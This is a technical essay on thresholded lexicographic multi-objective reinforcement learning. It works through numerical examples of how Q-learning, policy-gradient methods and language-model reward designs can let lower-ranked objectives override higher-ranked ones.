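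Tercan and Prabhu tried to correct the choice rule directly. Their cyclic action selection gives the second objective a threshold too, and if several actions meet both thresholds, it chooses among them by the top objective. With a second threshold of $-1$, both actions pass and the robot delivers, since 1 exceeds 0.9. With a second threshold of $-0.5$, only waiting passes and the robot is stuck again. In their experiments, success was highly sensitive to the two thresholds, which the designer has to set together with no intuitive guide.

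### Learning from what the agent really does

The robot's estimate assumes better behaviour than the robot will show. An obvious remedy is to learn the value of its actual behaviour, and Tercan and Prabhu tried this first. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, is an on-policy method, which means that it evaluates the policy the agent is following. It replaces the highest guess in the next state with the guess for the action $a'$ that the agent takes there:

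$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(r_1 + \gamma Q_1(s',a') - Q_1(s,a)\bigr).$$

In their experiments, the policy oscillated constantly. They explain that SARSA's convergence guarantee requires the agent to become greedy in the long run, always taking the action with the highest value. A thresholded agent should not be greedy on the top objective. In the test case with a threshold of 0.75, the desired action is C, although B has a higher value on that objective. Skalse and colleagues can include SARSA in their theorem because a tiny tolerance keeps the policy greedy on the top objective except for ties.

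The robot example shows how a method can oscillate, although a missing guarantee does not by itself cause this. Suppose the robot picks one of its two actions at random on one step in ten. If it delivers on the other steps, waiting is worth about 0.90, which passes the threshold, so it should switch to waiting. Once it waits on those steps, the value of waiting falls to about 0.31, which fails the threshold, so it should switch back to delivering, and the cycle can repeat.

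### Informed targets and their cycle

Tercan and Prabhu still thought the diagnosis was right, and their next version removed the dependence on the agent's exploratory moves. For two objectives, the update looks ahead to the action that the selection rule would choose in the next state, whatever the agent does while exploring:

$$\text{target} = r_1 + \gamma\, Q_1(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a' \in A_1(s')} Q_2(s',a').$$

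They call these informed targets. Extending them to more objectives is, they say, not necessarily straightforward.

The robot's estimates can now cycle. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate for delivering is already correct at 1, and the estimate for waiting starts at 0. The second objective favours waiting whenever the threshold permits it.

| Update to the value of waiting | Action the update looks ahead to | Target | New value |
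|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 2 | Deliver | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| 3 | Deliver | 0.900 | 0.788 |
| 4 | Wait | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| 5 | Wait | 0.673 | 0.711 |
| 6 | Wait | 0.640 | 0.675 |
| 7 | Deliver | 0.900 | 0.788 |

At the third update, the estimated value of waiting rises above the threshold of 0.7. Waiting is now acceptable, so the agent selects it based on the second objective, and the target drops to 0.9 times waiting's own estimated value. The estimate then shrinks by 5% per update until it falls below 0.7 at the sixth. Waiting is no longer acceptable, so the target returns to 0.9, and the seventh update raises the estimate above 0.7 again.

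A smaller learning rate narrows the swings but cannot end them, because no estimate of the value of waiting equals its own update target. Any estimate below 0.7 has a target of 0.9, and any estimate of 0.7 or more has a target below itself. Estimates of 0.699 and 0.701 have targets of 0.900 and 0.631, so unlike the clipped update, this one is not a contraction even for the top objective.

The values could settle here only under a random policy. If the robot waited with probability 20/27, or about 74%, waiting would have a value of exactly 0.7 and the robot's return would be about 0.78, enough to meet the threshold. But the selection rule always picks a single action, so it can't produce this policy.

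### A buffer, and the influence of the starting values

To keep the swings away from the decision, Tercan and Prabhu use a more lenient test inside the update than in the choice of action. They write it for a slack $\eta$ measured from the best value in each state. An action counts as acceptable to the update if

$$Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - \eta - b,$$

where $b$ is the buffer, while the agent still chooses actions without $b$. With a fixed threshold, the equivalent is to update with $\tau_1 - b$ and act with $\tau_1$.

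For the robot, a buffer of 0.05 lowers the update's threshold to 0.65. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the estimated value of waiting climbs past 0.65, but an update can raise it to at most 0.675 before the target drops. It then oscillates between about 0.64 and 0.675. The estimate stays below the 0.7 threshold the robot uses to choose actions, so the robot always delivers, and its policy converges even though the estimate never does. The buffer has to suit the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, a single update can raise the estimate from just under 0.65 to almost 0.78, which exceeds 0.7, so the robot starts waiting again.

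Tercan and Prabhu note that even when the policy settles, its quality depends on the initial values. For example, consider a robot at a house with two doors. At either door, it can deliver for a reward of 1 on the top objective or walk to the other door. On the second objective, walking from front to back earns 5, walking from back to front earns 1, and delivering earns nothing. The threshold is 0.85, the buffer is 0.02 and the discount factor is still 0.9.

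If the robot plans to deliver at the back door, walking there from the front is worth 0.9, which meets the threshold. Walking from the back to the front is worth only 0.81, which fails, because the robot would have to return to the back before delivering. So when it is at the back, it delivers there as planned. But the opposite plan, to deliver at the front and walk there if at the back, is just as consistent. Both plans meet the threshold, but a robot that starts at the front earns 5 on the second objective under the first plan and 0 under the second.

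Suppose the second objective's estimates already favour walking. If the value of walking from the front starts at 0.9 and that of walking from the back at 0, the robot settles on the better plan. Swapping those two numbers makes it settle on the worse one. In ordinary Q-learning, by contrast, the starting values affect only how long it takes to reach the same Q-table.

### Finding out which failure has occurred

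If an agent misbehaves, its designer can start by lowering the learning rate, which reduces noise. This let Ding and colleagues trace the wrong policy in *Space Traders* to the way the agent made decisions. If the policy keeps switching no matter how small the rate is, as the robot's does with informed targets and no buffer, there may be no consistent table of values for the agent to learn.

If the values settle, the designer can check them against trial runs. In each trial, the agent takes the action once and then acts optimally for the top objective. The designer averages the returns and clips the average at the threshold. For the gamble, the trials give 1 but the 1998 table holds 0.5, so the stored value is wrong. For the robot, the clipped trial average is 0.7, which matches its full value of 0.9 after clipping. The robot's own policy earns 0, so the problem is the choice rule, and switching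 from clipped to full values will not fix it.

In a converged table of full values, the highest top-objective value at the start state is the most that any policy can achieve. If that value is below the threshold, the threshold is globally unattainable. A table of clipped values can show the same shortfall even when some policy meets the threshold, so a designer who relies on it might lower the threshold unnecessarily.

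## How a lower-ranked objective comes to decide the action

With a threshold of 0.90 in the test case, the clipped order ranks B above A, because B earns 0.80 on the top objective and A earns only 0.60. If an agent picks A because it earns 10 on the second objective, the result is a priority inversion, in which the second objective determines a choice that the designer meant the first to determine. This can come from the way the agent scores its actions, from the reward in training or from errors in the value estimates.

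### What counts as an inversion

Suppose an agent picks action $a$ although action $b$ was available. The choice is a priority inversion if two conditions hold:

1. On the returns the two actions would really lead to, the stated order ranks $b$ above $a$, and objective $i$ is the first one that separates them.
2. The agent's preference for $a$ depends on objectives ranked below $i$. Lowering $a$'s values on those objectives, and changing nothing else, would make the agent prefer $b$.

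The second condition rules out cases where the agent misjudges the top objective rather than ignoring it. For example, if the agent wrongly estimates A's value on the top objective as 0.85, it picks A because A looks best on that objective, and it would do so whatever A earned on the second objective.

The first condition rules out cases where the designer wanted the lower-ranked objective to determine the action. With a threshold of 0.60, all three actions tie on the top objective after clipping, so choosing A for its value of 10 on the lower-ranked objective is correct. With a declared slack of 0.05, choosing C over B is also correct. Under the clipped order with a threshold of 0.90 and no slack, the same choice would be an inversion, so one can't recognise an inversion from behaviour alone. The definition also excludes some bad outcomes in which the agent applies its rule as written, such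 as when its threshold has sunk too far after poor early results or when it takes repeated detours within its slack.

The term is rare in work on ranked rewards. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses "advantage priority inversion" for a fault in training language models. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use that name but describes much the same fault, in which a secondary reward reverses the order set by the primary one.

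In the training that Yuan and colleagues examine, a model writes several answers to one problem. An answer's advantage is the distance of its reward above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and a positive advantage makes similar answers more likely. With a primary reward for correctness and an auxiliary one for brevity, the usual method adds the two advantages:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}}.$$

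An inversion occurs when the primary and auxiliary advantages have opposite signs and $\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}| > |A_{\text{pri}}|$. For example, a wrong but short answer might have a primary advantage of $-0.5$ and an auxiliary advantage of 1.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined advantage is 0.7, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes inversions rarer but cannot rule them out, because the sizes of the advantages vary from answer to answer.

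When the signs conflict, Yuan and colleagues replace the sum with

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left(1 - \tanh\frac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right),$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bracket is always positive, so the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage but not change its sign. In the example the result is about $-0.008$.

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. With PPO and the ordinary sum, the share of answers within the length limit rose from 56.7% to 76.9%, but accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.6%. With their correction, 80.3% of answers were within the limit and accuracy was 56.6%. Part of that gain comes from their method's use of separate value estimates for the two rewards. In a comparison that isolates the parts, accuracy was 54.5% with the sum, 55.7% with separate estimates,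 and 61.1% with both separate estimates and the correction.

The inversions described above occur with a weighted sum, which has no threshold and is not designed to respect a ranking, so they are unsurprising. A thresholded method is designed to respect the ranking, but it can still fail to do so when the threshold is unattainable.

### Scoring each action as a pass or a fail

The priority order fails most simply when the agent records only whether an action meets the threshold. Let an action's score on the top objective be 1 if $Q_1(s,a) \ge \tau_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let the second objective break ties. With a threshold of 0.90, A, B and C all score 0, so the second objective decides and the agent picks A, the worst of the three on the top objective.

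Clipping compares $\min(Q_1, \tau_1)$ instead, which leaves 0.60, 0.80 and 0.79 unchanged, so the agent can still distinguish a value just below the threshold from one far below it. The two rules give the same result unless the threshold exceeds the best achievable value.

| Threshold | Clipped order | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.60 | A | A |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.79 | C | C |
| Above 0.79, up to 0.80 | B | B |
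| Above 0.80 | B | A |

Tests with attainable thresholds would therefore never show which rule the agent uses. A cautious designer also does the most damage in the case shown in the last row. Suppose the top objective is safety and the designer raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81. This changes nothing under the clipped order, but under pass-or-fail scoring the agent switches from the safest action to the least safe one.

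A programmer can implement a pass-or-fail rule by accident. Tercan and Prabhu describe the acceptable actions in the 1998 method as those whose values exceed a given number. Under a literal reading, no action is acceptable when every action falls short. The program becomes pass-or-fail if it then restores the full list of actions and moves on to the next objective, instead of keeping only the actions with the highest value for the top objective.

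Penalties for failure can have the same effect. If the agent loses a fixed 100 points for missing the threshold, the totals are $-90$ for A, $-98$ for B and $-91$ for C, so it picks A. The penalty is the same for all three, so its size doesn't affect the choice.

An infinite penalty removes the inversion, but the agent then has no way to choose when every option fails, as happened when the safe route closed in *Space Traders*. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an action a reward of $\ln 1 = 0$ for each higher-priority constraint it satisfies and $\ln 0 = -\infty$ for each it violates. These rewards are summed, so every action that violates a constraint gets $-\infty$, no matter how many it violates.

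A penalty proportional to the shortfall reflects how far each action falls below the threshold, but it reintroduces an exchange rate between the objectives. With a penalty of 100 points per unit of shortfall, A scores $-20$, B scores $-8$ and C scores $-2$, so the agent chooses C. It chooses B only if the penalty exceeds 700 points per unit, because B is 0.01 better than C on the top objective and 7 worse on the second.

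Pass-or-fail scoring is the right rule if near misses are worthless, as they may be for the hungry ass. The designer's order then treats all failures as equal, so choosing A does not invert it. Pass-or-fail scoring becomes a problem when the designer cares how badly the agent fails but the program does not record the degree of failure.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Language-model training often rewards correctness as pass or fail, so every answer in a group can receive the same score. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their correctness advantages are zero, and any brevity reward alone determines how they rank. This danger led Jang and colleagues to use a fixed pass mark for correctness.

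Leng and colleagues prevent this with a gate that caps a failing answer's auxiliary score at its primary score. A wrong answer in mathematics has a primary score of 0, so it gets no credit for being short. Eight wrong answers therefore get identical scores, and the model learns nothing from them.

The gate does not limit the auxiliary reward when all eight answers are correct. Brevity can then rank the answers without causing an inversion, since they tie on correctness. But the common method that Leng and colleagues analyse divides each reward by its spread within the group, which inflates tiny differences. If one of eight correct answers scores 0.01 less on length than the others, its combined score is $-2.47$. In a group of four correct and four wrong answers, where the correct ones have full length scores, each wrong answer scores $-1.87$. Training therefore pushes the model away from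 the slightly longer correct answer more strongly than from the wrong ones.

Removing the auxiliary rewards raised the mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. Leng and colleagues instead make the smallest changes to the auxiliary scores that ensure an answer with a higher primary score never gets a lower auxiliary score, and that answers with a perfect primary score all get the same auxiliary score. This raised the average over 15 benchmarks by more than four points compared with the common method on each of the three models they trained.

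### A reward that changes form at the threshold

Some rewards use a threshold to decide which objectives to count. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals. A second model, the judge, scores each proposal 0 or 1 on nine items. The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks and a sound method. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length.

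Let $p$ be the number of primary items that a proposal meets and $s$ the number of secondary items. The published reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4,\\ p + s & \text{if } p < 4.\end{cases}$$

The secondary items count only while the primary ones are unsatisfied. This reverses the paper's own principle for lexicographic learning, that primary objectives come first and secondary ones count afterwards.

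| Primary items met | Reward with no secondary items | Reward with all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A proposal that meets all nine items earns 5. If it failed two primary items, such as feasibility and method, it would earn $3 + 4 = 7$, the highest reward available. At the switch, a proposal that meets four primary items earns 4, and losing one of them raises its reward if it meets at least two secondary items. A proposal that meets one primary item and all four secondary items earns 5, the same as one that meets all nine.

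If the model never reaches four primary items, its reward is the sum of nine equally weighted items, and primary items no longer take priority over secondary ones. One primary and four secondary items then score 5, while three primary items and one secondary item score 4. An agent with an unattainable threshold is in the same situation, and its lower-ranked objectives have the most influence when the higher-ranked ones are failing.

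According to the paper, the formula counts only the primary items near the top so that the secondary ones don't dilute the signal. Lower down, it counts all nine to give the model more frequent feedback and encourage progress on secondary items early in training. Both aims are reasonable, but the formula removes up to four points when the model succeeds.

The published results do not show a collapse. A judge not used in training scored proposals on 96 held-out research questions, before and after one round of written feedback. These totals are the sums of the average scores, excluding layout, on which every model was nearly perfect.

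| Stage and model | Primary items, out of 5 | Secondary items, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, untrained model | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| First draft, trained model | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| After feedback, untrained model | 2.68 | 1.66 |
| After feedback, trained model | 3.17 | 1.64 |

After feedback, the trained model beat the much larger Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five primary items. It was weaker on innovation and length, which *EvoIdeator* attributes to the priority of the primary items. The formula only partly supports this explanation, because all nine items count equally until a proposal meets four primary items, and the average proposal met fewer than four even after feedback. Some proposals probably did meet four, and innovation and length then earned them nothing.

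One would expect an average of 3.17 if training had taught the model to stop at three primary items, but also if feasibility and risk are hard to satisfy, as the other models' scores suggest. The paper does not include a second model trained with a reward that keeps the ranking, which would help separate the two explanations.

Such a reward is easy to write for yes-or-no items. With

$$r = 5\min(p, 4) + s,$$

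each primary item up to the fourth is worth more than all four secondary items together, so any two proposals rank as in the clipped order. Training maximises the average reward, however, and averages can still trade off. An average gain of 0.1 primary items is worth 0.5 points, less than an average gain of one secondary item.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, switches in the opposite direction from *EvoIdeator*. Its reward adds auxiliary points in proportion to a gate that opens as the answer improves:

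$$r = f + f\sigma(f)\,x,$$

where $f$ is the correctness score between 0 and 1, $x$ combines the auxiliary scores and $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. The gate $f\sigma(f)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at a score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Completely wrong answers therefore all earn 0, however well they do on the auxiliary scores.

The gate does not guarantee the ranking for partly correct answers. If $x$ can reach 1, an answer with a correctness score of 0.7 can earn $0.7 + 0.47 = 1.17$. A fully correct answer with $x = 0$ earns only 1. Whether this happens depends on the scale of the auxiliary scores, which the designer again has to choose.

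### Overestimates that clear the threshold

An agent with a sound scoring rule and a sound reward can still invert the ranking of its objectives if it estimates that it has met a threshold when it hasn't. Q-learning is prone to this error because its update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.80, and each estimate is independently 0.10 too high or too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.90 three times out of four and 0.70 otherwise, which averages 0.85.

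With one objective, overestimating every action's value by the same amount is harmless because it does not change the order of the actions. With a threshold, adding $\delta$ to every action's value on the top objective has the same effect on the choice as lowering the threshold by $\delta$. In the test case with a threshold of 0.90, the choice changes as follows.

| Overestimate of every top value | Actions that seem to pass | Choice |
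|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | B |
| 0.10 | B | B |
| 0.12 | B and C | C |
| 0.30 | A, B and C | A |

The last two rows are priority inversions. The agent estimates that several actions meet the threshold, so it chooses among them by the second objective, although none of them actually meets it. A threshold far above the best achievable value is less likely to cause this error than one just above it. With a threshold of 2, an overestimate of 0.30 still leaves every action below the threshold.

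An inversion can happen only when at least two actions seem to pass. If only one does, the agent takes it regardless of its second value, so the result is an ordinary mistake.

A version of deep-sea treasure shows how sensitive thresholds are to such errors. The agent chooses among ten possible trips, with time as the first objective, subject to a threshold, and treasure as the second. The simulation ran 1,000 trials for each error size. Each trial drew a random threshold, added the same error to every value on both objectives and recorded the trip that the agent would choose. Errors of any size left the choice under a weighted sum unchanged. Under the thresholded order, even very small errors led to a substantial number of wrong choices, and nearly all the choices were wrong as the errors grew towards 5.

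In one case, the threshold was a time return of $-13$, or at most 13 moves. One trip brings back a treasure worth 18.5 but takes 14 moves, so it should rank below the seven trips that meet the limit. Adding 2.5 to every value raises its time return to $-11.5$, which meets the threshold. Its treasure then moves it from eighth place to first, and the agent chooses it even though it exceeds the time limit.

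The thresholds in these trials ranged from $-20$ to 0 and the shortest trip takes one move, so about one threshold in twenty was unattainable. The published results do not report these cases separately. With a threshold of $-0.5$, for example, the agent should take the shortest trip, but an overestimate of 2 would make every trip of up to two moves seem acceptable, and the agent would then choose among them by treasure.

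Errors that differed between trips did more damage than errors that were the same for every trip. They also affected the weighted sum, but much less than the thresholded order.

The obvious remedy is to estimate values more accurately. Double Q-learning, for example, removes much of the upward bias by keeping two sets of estimates and using one to pick the next action and the other to value it. A designer who can bound the error can also raise the threshold by that amount. If no estimate is more than 0.15 too high, an agent with a threshold of 1.05 instead of 0.90 never accepts an action worth less than 0.90. It may fail to recognise an action that does meet the original threshold, but it then keeps maximising the top objective, so the error favours the higher-ranked objective.

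### Value lists that mix two plans

The stored values can also mislead the agent by describing a plan it will never carry out, a problem researchers call value function interference. It arises in versions of Q-learning that copy the whole list of values from the action the agent would choose next. If that choice keeps changing, the stored list mixes values from two different futures.

Suppose a robot's top objective has a threshold of 10 and rewards are not discounted. At a junction, the robot can take a north road worth $(10, 5)$ or a south road worth $(18, 5)$. The roads tie after clipping, since both are then worth $(10, 5)$. Reaching the junction gives a reward of $-3$ on the top objective, so the full trip is worth $(7, 5)$ by the north road and $(15, 5)$ by the south road. The robot could instead stay near its base, which is worth $(12, 0)$.

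If the robot breaks the tie at random while it learns, the stored value of heading for the junction stays around $(11, 5)$. Both this action and staying near the base then seem to meet the threshold, so the second objective decides between them and the robot sets off for the junction. If the robot always takes the north road after deployment, it earns 7 on the top objective and misses a threshold it could have met by staying. If it keeps choosing roads at random, it averages 11 on that objective and there is no inversion.

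The published test problem has the same structure, with three objectives and a different nonlinear way of scoring the list of returns. In the first state, action 1 leads to a second state, where two equally good actions return $(7, -1, -5)$ and $(7, -5, -1)$. Both are better than taking action 2 at the start. The learner's value for action 1 drifts along the line between these two lists, and across the middle 71% of that line it scores below action 2, so the agent takes action 2 even though it is worse.

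Each agent trained for 500 episodes, with 100 runs for every combination of learning rate and exploration rate. With random tie-breaking, agents ended up with the inferior policy in the great majority of runs across large ranges of these settings. Middling learning rates were the worst because they often leave the stored list halfway along the line. A small rate keeps the list near one end, and a large rate makes it jump from end to end.

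Always choosing the lower-numbered of two tied actions prevented 1,493 failures, equal to almost 30% of all runs. This rule favours action 1 in the first state, so part of the improvement might have been luck. However, always choosing the higher-numbered action, which favours action 2, still prevented 1,385 failures. Most of the benefit therefore came from breaking ties consistently. Neither rule prevented every failure, and at some settings every run still failed.

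Removing the tie helped more. When one of the tied actions returned 0.0001 less on the first objective, almost every run found the best policy, even with random tie-breaking. Such a difference would not always help a thresholded agent, because clipping erases it if both values are above the threshold. The robot's roads, for example, already differ by 8 on the top objective and still tie.

If the agent cannot reach the top threshold from the junction either, two roads tie on the top objective only when their top values are equal, and mixing equal values changes nothing. Ties can therefore cause interference only if the agent can meet the threshold in some later state, even if it cannot meet it from the start. Without an exact tie, changing estimates can still make the agent switch between actions, and the action that a neural network rates highest is known to change very often during training.

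A more thorough remedy is to learn the probability of each possible list of returns instead of one average list. The agent would then learn that the trip through the junction yields 7 half the time and 15 half the time, rather than a steady 11. Another is to apply the designer's scoring rule at every step to the rewards collected so far, and train an ordinary single-reward learner on the changes in that score. Both remedies score each episode separately and then average the scores. The clipped order averages the returns before clipping them, so adopting either remedy also changes what it means to meet the threshold.

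## Policy-gradient methods under an unreachable threshold

Thresholded Q-learning makes many of its mistakes because it tests every action in every state against the same threshold. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without this test, and evaluate it by its return from the starting state, which is also how the clipped order compares policies.

The policy is usually a neural network that takes in a state and gives a probability for each action. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $J_i(\theta)$ the return on objective $i$ from the start. The gradient $\nabla J_i$ has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which a small change in $\theta$ raises $J_i$ fastest. The agent takes a small step in that direction, estimates the gradient again and repeats. REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, estimates the gradient from a complete episode.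 It makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the rewards that followed.

This approach avoids two of the earlier failures. A robot that waits at a customer's door forever has a return of 0, so it misses a threshold of 0.7 however good each single wait looks. Rewards from early in the episode also count toward the total, so a robot that has delivered 8 parcels needs only 2 more to reach 10. The policy can also randomise. If the robot at the door waits with a probability of about 81% at each step, its discounted return equals the 0.7 threshold, a compromise that thresholded Q-learning cannot reach.

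### Bending one gradient to protect another

With several objectives, the gradients may point in conflicting directions. Tercan and Prabhu combine them with their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), which chooses each step as follows:

1. Find the highest-ranked objective whose return is below its threshold. If there is none, take the last objective.
2. Use that objective's gradient as the proposed direction.
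3. Compare the proposal with the gradient of each higher-ranked objective, and bend it wherever it would lower one of them.
4. If the result still conflicts with any of these gradients, stop.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of the top and second objectives are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. A step along $(-1, 1)$ would lower the top objective. Projecting that step at a right angle to $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$, the closest direction that does not lower it. Jang and colleagues apply the same projection to a teacher's advice when they train their language model.

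A right angle is safe only for infinitely small steps. Someone who walks straight ahead across the slope of a round hill ends up slightly lower, because the contour line curves away. In an illustration by Tercan and Prabhu, one such step takes the protected function from 0.5 down to 0.4. They therefore require the direction $x$ to make an angle of at most $90° - \Delta$ with each protected gradient $g$. The directions that qualify form a cone around $g$:

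$$g \cdot x \ge \sin\Delta\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

With $\Delta = 10°$, the direction in the example becomes about $(0.14, 0.80)$, so the step also raises the top objective a little. A larger $\Delta$ protects the top objective more but slows progress on the second.

The cone protects an objective's current level, which may be higher than its threshold. If the car's safety return is 12 and its threshold is 10, the basic algorithm will not trade the surplus for a gain on traffic rules, although the clipped order favors that trade. An optional setting removes the protection from any objective that exceeds its threshold by more than a chosen buffer. Tercan and Prabhu tried it on two hill-shaped functions of two variables, with a threshold of $-0.5$ on the first. With the setting on, the second function reached $-0.554$ instead of $-0.580$, and the first ended at $-0.496$ instead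 of $-0.450$. The path zigzagged because the algorithm repeatedly lowered the first function too far and then had to correct for it.

If every objective is a concave function of the parameters (a single hill without separate peaks), its slope changes at a limited rate, and the steps are small enough, each step of the basic algorithm provably raises the objective it is working on and lowers none of the higher-priority ones. This continues until that objective reaches its maximum or no direction lies inside all the cones. The guarantee does not cover the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments, because the return of a neural-network policy is rarely concave in its parameters and REINFORCE only estimates the gradients.

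### Stuck on the top objective

If the threshold on the top objective is higher than any achievable return, step 1 selects that objective every time. No objective ranks above it, so there is nothing to check in step 3, and the algorithm follows $\nabla J_1$ unchanged, without ever using the gradients of the lower-ranked objectives. Tercan and Prabhu's proof for two objectives includes this case, in which their method reduces to ordinary gradient ascent on the first objective.

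The first of their two test functions has its maximum, 0, at the origin. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of $-0.5$, the algorithm would climb to the origin and stay there. The second function's value there is $-1.25$, worse than the $-0.554$ the algorithm reached under the attainable threshold.

The clipped order also maximises the top objective here, so in the test case both it and LPA lead to B, which earns 0.80 on the top objective and 2 on the second. They differ when actions tie on the top objective. If action D, which earns 0.80 and 5, is added again, the clipped order prefers D to B. When LPA reaches a mixture of B and D, the gradient of the top objective is zero, but the return of 0.80 is still below the threshold of 0.90. Step 1 therefore keeps selecting the top objective, and the policy stops changing. How often the agent chooses D depends on the initial parameters and on noise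 during training. The Lagrangian method of Skalse and colleagues would move to D, because it turns to the second objective once progress on the first stops.

Near-ties are also a practical problem. Suppose the agent chooses between B and C with equal probability, where C earns 0.79 on the first objective and 9 on the second, and the network has one adjustable score per action. The gradient for B's score is then $0.5 \times (0.80 - 0.795) = 0.0025$, so the policy moves toward B very slowly. If training stops early, the average return on the second objective could be anywhere between 2 and 9, and that objective will not have influenced the result.

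Lowering the threshold to the best achievable value, 0.80, leaves the clipped order unchanged and does not help. A network of this kind gives every action a nonzero probability, so its return on the original three actions approaches 0.80 without reaching it. The method optimizes the second objective only if the threshold is strictly below 0.80.

Even then, the wait can be long. For a concave objective with maximum $M$, Tercan and Prabhu show that gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$ reaches the threshold within

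$$\frac{\lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2}{2\alpha\,(M - \tau_1)}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta^*$ the best one. If these are one unit apart and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the limit is 500 steps for a threshold 0.1 below the maximum and 50,000 for a threshold 0.001 below it. During a training run of ordinary length, a threshold just below the maximum can therefore look the same as one above it.

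### One lucky episode

So far we have assumed that the exact returns are available. Tercan and Prabhu's reinforcement learning version of the algorithm instead uses the rewards from a single episode to check whether an objective has reached its threshold. It adds these rewards without discounting, which removes one difficulty in the maze because a detour to the goal earns the same total as the direct route. However, the total from one episode is a poor estimate of the average return.

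Suppose the top objective in the test case is the probability of success, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. No action succeeds 90% of the time, so the threshold of 0.90 is unattainable on average, but every successful episode has a total reward of 1, which exceeds it. After a success with action B, the algorithm therefore counts the top objective as having reached its threshold and moves on to the second.

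The cone gives no protection in this one-step task. REINFORCE estimates both gradients from the same action, so after a success they point the same way and differ only in length. The agent then makes the action more likely in proportion to the second return. After a failure, the top reward is 0, so the estimated gradient is zero and the policy does not change. With plain gradient steps, the agent therefore maximises the chance of success multiplied by the second return.

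| Action | Chance of success | Second objective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 6.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.79 | 9 | 7.11 |

The agent moves toward C, although both the clipped order and LPA with exact returns lead to B. If A earned 12 on the second objective instead of 10, its product would be 7.2 and the agent would move toward A, the least successful action. The noisy test in step 1 causes this priority inversion.

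Averaging over many episodes would largely prevent this. Over 1,000 episodes, B's observed success rate has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so it would almost never reach 0.90. However, the agent would have to run many episodes with the same policy before each decision about which objective to follow.

### Two mazes and a fruit tree

Tercan and Prabhu tested the method on tasks where thresholded Q-learning fails. In the first maze, the primary objective was to avoid penalty tiles, with a small reward for reaching the goal, and the secondary objective was to finish quickly. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In the second maze, the primary objective was to reach the goal and the secondary objective was to avoid penalty tiles. Four of ten runs reached the same success rate.

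In a successful run on the second maze, the agent at first reached the goal often, then less often as it began to avoid penalties. The authors think it was trying policies that stay in place, which avoid every penalty tile. Later, the success rates for reaching the goal and avoiding penalties rose together. The authors made the network's choices more random to keep the agent exploring until training turned to the second objective.

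These results show that the method can solve both kinds of task, but not that it does so reliably. With ten runs per maze, the true success rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93% in the first maze and between 12% and 74% in the second. Tercan and Prabhu expect less noisy policy-gradient methods to do better.

Their third task, fruit-tree navigation, has six objectives. The agent makes five left-or-right choices to reach one of 32 fruits, each with its own amounts of six nutrients, and has to find the fruit that fits the user's preferences. Thresholded Q-learning failed to find it, as did the projection method with $\Delta = 0$, which allows directions at a right angle to the protected gradients. The method succeeded with a suitable positive angle, in averages over three runs, but the result depended heavily on the angle. A designer who uses LPA therefore has to tune the angle as well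 as the thresholds.

All three tasks had a policy that met the requirements, so these experiments do not test the behaviour under an unreachable threshold. That behaviour follows from the algorithm and the proof.

### Dropping a constraint without regard to rank

The right-angle method comes from earlier work on constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (Uchibe and Doya, 2009) trains an agent to maximise one main reward while keeping the averages of several other rewards above thresholds. When the policy violates a constraint, the update has two parts. The first follows the main reward's gradient after removing the part that would change the constrained average, and the second pushes the policy back toward meeting the constraint.

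With an unreachable threshold, the main reward would therefore still shape the parts of the policy that do not affect the constraint, so it could break a tie. In LPA, by contrast, such a threshold prevents the lower-ranked objectives from influencing the policy.

When several constraints together leave no room for the main gradient, Uchibe and Doya calculate a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. If any multiplier is negative, they drop the constraint with the largest one and try again. Tercan and Prabhu, who cite the pair's earlier paper, *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008), describe the rule as ignoring the most violated constraints until a direction exists. Following the two descriptions can lead to dropping different constraints, because a multiplier depends on how the gradients line up, not on the size of the shortfall.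 Neither description accounts for rank, so a car with constraints on safety and traffic rules might have its safety constraint dropped. Tercan and Prabhu reject the rule for ranked objectives for this reason.

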